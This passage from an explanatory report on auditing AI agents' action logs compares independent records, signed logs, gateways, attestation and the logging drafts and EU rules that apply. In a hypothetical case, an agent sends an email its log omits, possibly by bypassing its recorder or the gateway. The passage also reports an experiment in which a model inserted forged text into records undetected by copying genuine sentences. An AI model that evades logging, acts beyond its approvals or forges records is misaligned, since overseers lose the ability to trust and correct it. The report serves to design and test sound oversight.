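*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* addresses this gap with a second record of the same actions, written by a party that neither the agent nor its operators control. The auditor checks that every entry in each record has a match in the other. Financial auditors use the same method to check that recorded events happened and that every event was recorded.

The paper illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. Under the firm's policy, a person must approve each attachment and recipient before the agent sends anything outside. The agent's hash-chained, signed log passes verification and contains three external emails with attachments. But the firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, shows four from the agent's account.

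The extra email proves that a message with a particular recipient and attachment left that account, and that the agent's log doesn't cover everything the account sent. It doesn't prove that the agent sent the message. The agent may have bypassed its recorder, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The firm's approval log has no approval for the email, so the agent violated the policy if it sent the email. But the policy applies only to the agent, so the verdict on this email is "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender.

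A mail gateway that recorded which program connected to it could settle the question. The operator could also give every run its own mail credentials. If only run-0417 had the credentials used to send the second email, the auditor could rule out an ordinary user of a shared account, though not someone who had stolen the credentials.

For run-0417, the comparison could have these results:

| Log of run-0417 | Mail gateway's log | What the auditor can conclude |
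|---|---|---|
| Entry 3 | A delivery with the same recipient and content hash | The email went out as logged |
| No entry | A delivery from the agent's account | An email left the account unrecorded, and its sender is not yet known |
| Entry 3 | No delivery | The entry is false, the email never reached the gateway, or it took another route |
| Entry 3 | A delivery with a different content hash | The recorder and the gateway did not process the same content |

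The case in the last row could have an innocent cause, because many mail gateways add a disclaimer to outgoing messages. The gateway should therefore hash the message before changing it, or hash only the attachments, as the gateway in the paper does.

Each delivery has to match a different entry. If the agent sent the same email twice and the recorder logged it once, a program that checked only whether each delivery had a matching entry would accept both. Dai and colleagues discovered this weakness when they gave a language model their matching rules and asked it to add false text to records without detection. The model failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text, but succeeded in all 35 attempts when it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. They then allowed each piece of text in the outside log to match only once, and the model failed in all 50 attempts of the next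 round.

Unaltered records also differ from independent ones in harmless ways, so the matching program needs exceptions. In one test by Dai and colleagues, the program falsely flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions they had named in advance. Most of the false alarms occurred because the output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model and so never passes through the proxy. After they added exceptions for such cases, the program flagged only one record, but by then they had read the records concerned. The harder test, in which they fixed all the rules first, is better evidence that the exceptions work.

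The researchers based each exception on an item's position or structure rather than its wording. They dropped an early exception for any text that contained one of aider's standard error messages, because a forger could include the same words.

### True actions with false results

A recorder can log the right tool call but a false result, because many results come from software it has to trust. Entry 3 contains a hash of the mail server's reply. If the server wrongly reported success, the recorder would still sign the entry. Basu excludes faulty tools from what NabaOS protects against. Of the answers NabaOS labelled fully verified, 1.3 percent were wrong, mostly because the tool's output contained an error.

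The published formula for a receipt's authentication code covers only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. It omits the number of results, although the paper states that changing this number would invalidate the code. Someone who could edit stored receipts could therefore change "3 emails found" to "5 emails found" without the key. A checker with the tool's original output could detect the change by hashing the output and counting the emails again.

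Dai and colleagues created a case in which even the model's traffic contained a false test result. A small program intercepted the output of a failing test and changed it to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the record and the proxy's log agreed. But the monitor had logged the exit code of the test process, which still indicated failure. The monitor detected the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to change, and raised no alarm in 14 comparison runs.

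An auditor can't detect every false result from exit codes. If the same program changed the text returned by a successful database query, the process would still end normally. To check the query in run-0417, the auditor would need the database's own record of the rows it returned.

### What the time in an entry proves

The time in an entry comes from the recorder's clock, so a signature shows only what time the recorder wrote down. Outside evidence can narrow down when the recorder signed the entries. If the customer chose a nonce at 14:00 and the recorder put it in entry 0, the recorder must have signed the whole log after 14:00. If a time-stamping service also issued a token for $h_5$ at 14:10, all six entries existed by then. Together, these show that the recorder signed the entries between 14:00 and 14:10, whatever times they contain.

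A complete and valid log can help narrow down when an entry was written, but not when the agent acted. A dishonest recorder could wait until 14:09 to log an email that the agent sent before lunch. The mail gateway's delivery time would be better evidence of when the email left.

Comparing times from different machines is risky when the order of events matters. In one example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the approval server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. If the server's clock was five seconds slow, the approval came after the email had left. The paper recommends that the gateway check for an approval before it delivers anything. The order would then follow from how the gateway works, so nobody would have to compare clocks.

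An independent log can have the same weakness. Dai and colleagues chained the rows of their outside log with hashes that did not cover the times, so someone with the database owner's rights could change a time without breaking the chain. They point this out and call the fix trivial.

### Moving the log to another machine

*aiAuthZ* puts the policy and a hash-chained log on a gateway outside the agent's machine. Before a tool call runs, the agent's runtime sends it to the gateway, which checks who asked for the call and whether that person is allowed to make it. The gateway then logs its decision. An agent that takes over its own machine has no credentials for changing the log.

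The gateway can record only the calls it receives. In tests with two agent runtimes, the built-in shell, file and web tools stayed enabled alongside the gateway. The model performed the sensitive action with a built-in tool, and the gateway never received a request. If the agent in run-0417 sent its second email that way, the email would be missing from both logs.

*aiAuthZ* includes three defences against this. A checking program scans the runtime's configuration for built-in tools that duplicate the gateway's. A restricted network setup leaves the gateway as the agent's only route out. A credential broker keeps passwords on the gateway, so a script on the agent's machine can't log in to the mail server. The paper calls the broker the strongest defence, but the broker doesn't prevent actions that need no password, such as posting the database rows to a public website. The restricted network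 seems more important for coverage. Dai and colleagues used a similar restriction in their harder test, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

By default, the gateway decides whether a call may proceed, and the runtime carries out permitted calls. An entry for an email therefore shows that the gateway permitted the email, not that the runtime sent it. A compromised runtime could request permission for one email and send a different one. An optional mode, in which the gateway forwards permitted calls itself, would give the auditor better evidence.

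If the operator runs the gateway, the log is also only the operator's own account of events. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* authenticates messages with keys it shares with its users, so it could fabricate a user's request. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that its records prove nothing to an outsider who distrusts the operator.

An outsider can check the log against records from a company that handles the agent's traffic for other reasons. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator of their outside log is honest, but they tested one way to avoid relying on that assumption. They retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the harder test. Each copy matched their log byte for byte, and the matching programs gave the same results with either. For run-0417, the provider's copy would include the second email if the model had requested it in a tool call. This check isn't possible when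 the operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because no outside provider has copies of the calls.

### Attesting the recorder's software

Moving the log does not help if an intruder controls the recorder. *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), an Internet-Draft, notes that a compromised machine can still present a valid certificate. Similarly, a compromised recorder can still sign entries with the key that the auditor pinned.

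Remote attestation is meant to detect whether the operator has loaded a modified recorder that skips certain emails. The processor hashes the software loaded into a protected part of the machine and signs that hash, called a measurement, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor compares the measurement with that of a known version of the recorder. If they match, the operator didn't load a modified one.

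TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) applies attestation to AI agents. The company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then handed its governance to the Linux Foundation (2026) in August. According to the project page for *TRACE v0.1*, a developer preview, one signed record contains the software's measurement, a hash of the policy in force, and a hash and count of the agent's tool calls.

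OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that if TRACE were widely used, people could limit what agents may do and "prove what they actually did" (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). OPAQUE sells the kind of protected computing that TRACE relies on. The second half of his claim is too strong. The sample record includes a count of three tool calls, but the reference software enforces policy only on calls that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and tools. A script that contacted a mail server directly would presumably not be counted. An auditor would also need the full list of calls, since the record contains only its hash.

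A matching measurement shows which software was loaded, but not that it worked as intended. An approved recorder with a bug that drops entries still has a matching measurement. *TRACES* (2024), a paper about embedded devices that is unrelated to TRACE, adds that ordinary attestation can't detect attacks that leave the code unchanged. For example, an attacker can exploit a memory error to make approved instructions run in an order the programmer never intended. Some systems therefore also attest the path the program took, but the sample TRACE record has no field for this.

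Attestation doesn't make times reliable either. In the sample record, the issue time converts to 23 June 2025, but the registry address is dated 23 June 2026. This is probably a mistake in the example, but a processor would sign a record with either date.

Attestation could give better evidence of coverage if the measurement included the agent's network restrictions as well as its recorder. An auditor could then check that the approved setup let the agent reach the outside only through a gateway that logs every connection. The gateway's log would show the second email in run-0417 even if the recorder had missed it. The auditor would still have to examine the approved software for ways around the gateway, because the measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of errors.

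## Which existing formats, standards and laws require these checks?

None of the eight published designs compared below requires all the checks that run-0417 needs. Six have come up already, including the Go package *chain* and Kuan's logging package, Halo-record. One of the other two is a research prototype, described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), that hashes an agent's events together and regularly writes the result to a public blockchain. The other is Asqav, a commercial open-source Python package that signs agents' actions. Its developer sets out the rules for its records in an Internet-Draft, *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026).

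In the table, "not described" means that the documentation does not mention a feature, although the software may have it.

| Design and version | Key from outside the log | Signed name for the log | Caller states the expected name | Detects a cut at the end | Separate answer for a valid prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIVS (Stone), draft 01, September 2026 | No | Session, if the bundle is signed | Not described | Not by its written steps | No |
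| Sahu, draft 00, August 2026 | Required | None | No name to compare | No | No |
| Msebenzi, draft 00, July 2026 | Optional | Session, in every record | Not described | If the file has a checkpoint | No |
| *The Agent Record*, draft 01, August 2026 | Required for any verdict above "unanchored" | Log name, in every checkpoint | Not described | Up to the last witnessed checkpoint | No |
| *chain*, 0.1.2, July 2026 | Required | Stream, in the checkpoint | For snapshots only | Up to the signed size | No |
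| Halo-record, 2026 | No signatures | No signatures | Not described | With a witness | Separate command for completeness |
| Asqav (Gomes Marques), draft 07, July 2026 | Offline check takes a saved key set | Issuer, plus an identifier for multi-step tasks | Not in the offline example | Not by links alone | Offline check covers one record at a time |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues, September 2026 | Recorder's blockchain account and contract | Recorder, but no run | Recorder, but not the run | Up to the last blockchain entry | "Incomplete", not defined |

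Most of the designs that use signatures now let the caller supply the key, but far fewer let the caller specify which log to expect. An auditor who uses any of these formats for run-0417 will probably have to write her own check that the log's name matches the one she expects. With Sahu's format, she must first agree with the operator on where to put the name.

The verifier in the Agent Flight Recorder returns "verified", "tampered" or "incomplete". The paper does not define "incomplete", which could mean either that the log is a valid prefix or that the caller failed to supply a proof. Asqav's offline check returns INCOMPLETE when the auditor's computer lacks the library for checking a signature, regardless of whether the log is complete. This is better than AIVS's script, which can return the code for success when the library is missing.

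*The Agent Record* uses four verdicts to grade the evidence for who signed a record and when: "witnessed", "consistent-unwitnessed", "unanchored" and "diverged". An operator could still get a "witnessed" verdict by handing over an old export of an agent's record with the genuine countersigned checkpoint from that time, even if the agent had acted since then.

AIVS's verification steps don't detect a cut, even though Stone's signature covers a hash computed from all the entries' hashes. The verifier recomputes the links between the entries, reads the signed hash from a separate file and checks the signature over it, but never recomputes that hash from the entries to compare the two. The storage firm's employee could therefore delete entries 4 and 5, or rewrite the whole log and recompute its links, and leave the signature file alone. A verifier that followed the steps literally would find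 an unbroken chain and a genuine signature. The bundle's metadata also includes the number of actions, but no step checks it. Comparing the recomputed hash with the signed one would fix the problem, and Stone's own software may already do this.

### What the Agent Flight Recorder's measurements cover

The Agent Flight Recorder does not sign each event. It links events in a hash chain and collects every 100 of them into a Merkle tree, a batch that the paper calls an epoch. If $M_t$ is the root of the tree for epoch $t$, the recorder computes

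$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1}),$$

where $\parallel$ joins two values end to end, and writes $R_t$ to a blockchain in a signed transaction. Each value depends on the one before, so a verifier can detect a missing epoch.

To measure the overhead, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated artificial runs of up to 10,000 tool calls. There were eight kinds of calls, such as file reads, database queries and approvals, and about 15 percent of the calls ran at the same time as others. The researchers repeated each test 30 times on one Apple computer, adding one layer of protection at a time.

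| What the recorder does | Median time per event | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|
| Writes plain JSON | 20.3 microseconds | 272 bytes |
| Writes structured events in CBOR | 6.0 | 476 |
| Adds a hash chain | 48.2 | 477 |
| Adds Merkle trees | 48.8 | 512 |
| Adds signed blockchain transactions | 47.6 | 512 |

According to the paper's abstract, the full system "adds" about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but those are totals, and the increase over plain JSON is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Either time is negligible beside a tool call, since recording all six entries of run-0417 would take about 0.3 milliseconds. The slowest 1 percent of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder builds a tree and signs a transaction at every hundredth event. A production system could do that in the background.

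The researchers also replayed five real runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, with 38 events in total. The full system added about 14 microseconds per event, so the artificial workload does not seem to have made the design look faster than it is.

These figures don't show the overhead of signing every entry, as Sahu and Msebenzi require, because the prototype signs only once per epoch. The paper also reports no verification time. Checking a log involves much the same hashing as writing it, so verification is probably fast, but an auditor with millions of events would have to measure it.

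Writing to the blockchain costs money, and the operator has to balance that against the number of recent events left unprotected. The researchers sent 100 transactions on a test network and used the measured computation to project the price for 100,000 events. With epochs of 100 events, they estimated \$6,885 on Ethereum's main network and \$2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, epochs of that size leave up to 100 seconds of activity unprotected. Epochs of ten events would cut this to ten seconds and raise the price on the cheaper network to \$22.95. The dollar amounts will change with fees and exchange rates, and only the ratios between them are likely to hold.

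To test tampering, the researchers edited, deleted or reordered events at ten positions in a 10,000-event log, including the last two. With only a hash chain, the verifier missed the edit and the deletion of the final event because no later event contained its hash. With Merkle trees, it detected all ten edits and all ten deletions because it could compare the final event with the hash committed when the epoch closed. Only the blockchain entries exposed a second history of the same run, which they did in all ten tests. Each 100 percent detection rate in the paper is therefore based on ten cases in a single run of the tests.

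The test's 10,000 events divide evenly into epochs of 100, so every event belonged to a closed epoch. Run-0417 has only six events. With the same setting, its epoch would still be open when the agent finished, and nothing on the blockchain would cover them unless the recorder closed the epoch early. The paper acknowledges that after a break-in, detecting the removal of a log's end requires a copy on another machine.

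Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five ways to anchor a log and argue that only a blockchain lets two organizations settle a dispute without agreeing beforehand whose records to trust. They did not test the alternatives, such as a transparency log or a time-stamping service. Their claim also depends on the auditor knowing which blockchain account and contract belong to the recorder, which the paper partly acknowledges. The operator publishes these separately, so it could anchor two histories from two accounts and, once a dispute began, name the account with the more convenient history. The auditor therefore needs to know the account in advance, for the same reason that she needs a pinned key.

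The blockchain also contains only hashes, so someone still has to give the auditor the events. The recorder can encrypt each event with a separate key, which lets an operator disclose selected events and keep the rest private. But if a court compels the operator to hand over the key for a whole epoch, the auditor can read every event in it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their paper's goals. The recorder protects only the events that reach it, so if an agent bypasses it, those actions are not recorded. They suggest attesting the gateway that tool calls pass through, much as TRACE attests an agent's software, but leave this to future work.

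Their structured events make a log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on the proper field returned only that one. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, and compared their format with plain JSON rather than a mature audit system.

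### Does omitting an entry break Asqav's chain?

In *Asqav*, an April 2026 Help Net Security article, Gomes Marques says that altering or omitting an entry breaks the chain and makes verification fail. Whether this is true of omissions depends on how the entry went missing.

Suppose run-0417 used Asqav and the employee removed entry 4. The claim would be right, because entry 5 contains the hash of entry 4, but the verifier has to check that link. According to Asqav, the package's offline function takes one record and a saved set of keys, and it compares the hashes only if the caller also supplies the previous record. If an auditor checked the five remaining records without supplying their predecessors, all five would pass.

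If the employee removed entries 4 and 5, no link among the remaining entries would break. One continuous chain per agent, which Asqav's *AI agent governance* also indicates, would reveal the removal only if the auditor received the first record of run-0418, because that record would contain the hash of entry 5. The chain wouldn't reveal such a removal from the agent's latest run, which has no run after it and is usually the one in question after an incident.

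Gomes Marques's draft also requires a timestamp from an outside service, but a timestamp can't show where a log ended.

The claim is wrong if the recorder never wrote the entry. Asqav creates records through integrations with five agent frameworks, or when a programmer marks a function or a sequence of steps for signing. If the programmer forgot to mark the function that sent the second email, Asqav would not record it, and the next record would link to entry 3 with no sign of a gap. The claim would be accurate if it covered only the removal of a signed entry from the middle of a chain.

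Gomes Marques also defines an "Audit Pack" for regulators, a single file that contains the records, the hashes that link them and the public keys for checking them. An auditor who used only the keys in the pack would have the same problem as with an AIVS bundle, so she should compare them with keys she obtained elsewhere.

### What standing these documents have

Five of the eight designs are Internet-Drafts by individuals. Anyone can submit one, and the IETF does not endorse a draft by posting it. Each carries a notice that it is valid for at most six months and should be cited only as "work in progress". The five will expire between 21 January and 8 March 2027 unless their authors replace them. A statement in a draft that a verifier "MUST" do something binds only people who choose to implement that draft.

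The drafts have also had little independent testing. The test proposed in *The Agent Record* is that two outside programmers should be able to build verifiers from its text alone and get identical verdicts, but none has yet done so. Sahu describes four verifiers as independent, but the fourth is a mode of a command-line tool that already uses the first one's code, and all four seem to come from the same vendor, so their agreement is weak evidence.

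RFC 9943, published in June 2026, has a firmer status because it belongs to the permanent series in which internet standards appear, although not every RFC is a standard. It describes an architecture for transparency services, designed with supply chains in mind. A company signs a statement, such as a description of a software release, and the service returns a receipt when it registers the statement.

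An operator could register run-0417's checkpoints with such a service, but RFC 9943 does not define what an agent's log should contain. Neither Msebenzi nor Sahu requires the architecture, though Msebenzi describes it as a possible carrier for agent records and Sahu as a possible place to anchor the latest hash. *The Agent Record* describes itself as an application of the architecture but cites it as RFC 9902, apparently by mistake.

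Another draft, *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS), has the backing of an IETF working group and describes how to identify AI agents and control what they may do. Its first working-group version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims-00, dates from September 2026. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, AIMS states that audit records must be tamper-evident and should let investigators reconstruct what an agent did and what authority it had. Like the individual drafts, it may still change.

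The seven minimum fields that AIMS lists for an audit record include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. A record with only these fields could show that the agent in run-0417 sent an email and deleted a table, but not who the email went to or which table was deleted. The signatures would verify, but an investigator still wouldn't know whether the agent had permission to delete that table. The arguments hash in run-0417's entries is meant to resolve this. In its 2026 list of risks for agent software, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, asks operators to log such arguments, so an operator who followed both documents would have a more complete record.

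The draft is stricter about approvals. Under AIMS, a user's click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window is not enough to authorize an action. The operator must connect the click to a permission issued by a separate authorization server, which gives an auditor a record of the approval that the agent did not write. Each operator decides which actions need a person's approval.

### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

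The European Union's AI Act is the law that these drafts mention most often. Article 12 says that high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, which Asqav's developer wrote in April 2026, explains that the logs must serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
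- supporting the provider's monitoring of the system after its release
- letting the organization that uses the system monitor its operation.

Related articles require providers to explain how users can collect and interpret the logs, and require companies to keep them for at least six months. Other laws can require longer retention. For example, Gomes Marques's draft cites a six-year rule for documentation under US health-privacy regulations.

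Article 12 does not require a particular file format, signatures, hash chains or pinned keys. As *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out, it also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them. An operator could probably meet the requirement with an ordinary log that it can edit freely. A customer who wants to check the log should therefore have the contract specify the recorder's public key, how the operator names its runs, and an outside party to keep checkpoints.

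The April article overstates the connection between signing and the law. It argues that logs have no evidential value if someone could alter them undetected, but the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion learned a great deal by comparing unsigned records with one another. It also claims that any system of signed and chained receipts satisfies the intent of Article 12 if the agent can't access the key. Such a system could still fail to record the risky situations that Article 12 mentions. Stone similarly lists AIVS as satisfying the content requirements of Article 19, which concerns keeping logs. A file format can't meet that duty, because it depends on what the operator does with the files.

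Many agents fall outside these rules. The Act classifies systems by their use and does not mention AI agents by name. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as scoring credit applications, filtering job applicants and triaging emergency calls. An agent that releases software, like the one in run-0417, would probably be covered only if it worked on something the Act treats as high-risk. An agent that rejected job applicants would probably be covered even if it made far fewer tool calls.

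The logging duties do not apply yet. The April article gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for Annex III systems, but an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed it. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

### Two logging standards close to completion

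Standards bodies are preparing more detailed rules, which may be ready before those dates. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was an ordinary draft in April 2026. By 28 August it had reached stage 50.20, the start of the vote on a final draft, and as of September it had not been published. Sahu says it specifies what information AI system logs should contain, but not a common record format with protection against tampering. If that remains true of the published text, two companies could both follow the standard and produce logs that need different verifiers.

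The European draft, prEN 18229-1, is the first part of a framework for trustworthy AI and covers logging. It was listed as "under approval" on 29 September 2026. It could have more practical effect than the international standard because, under the AI Act, a system that follows a European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, already calls for event logging, but Stone notes that it defines no data structure for the events.
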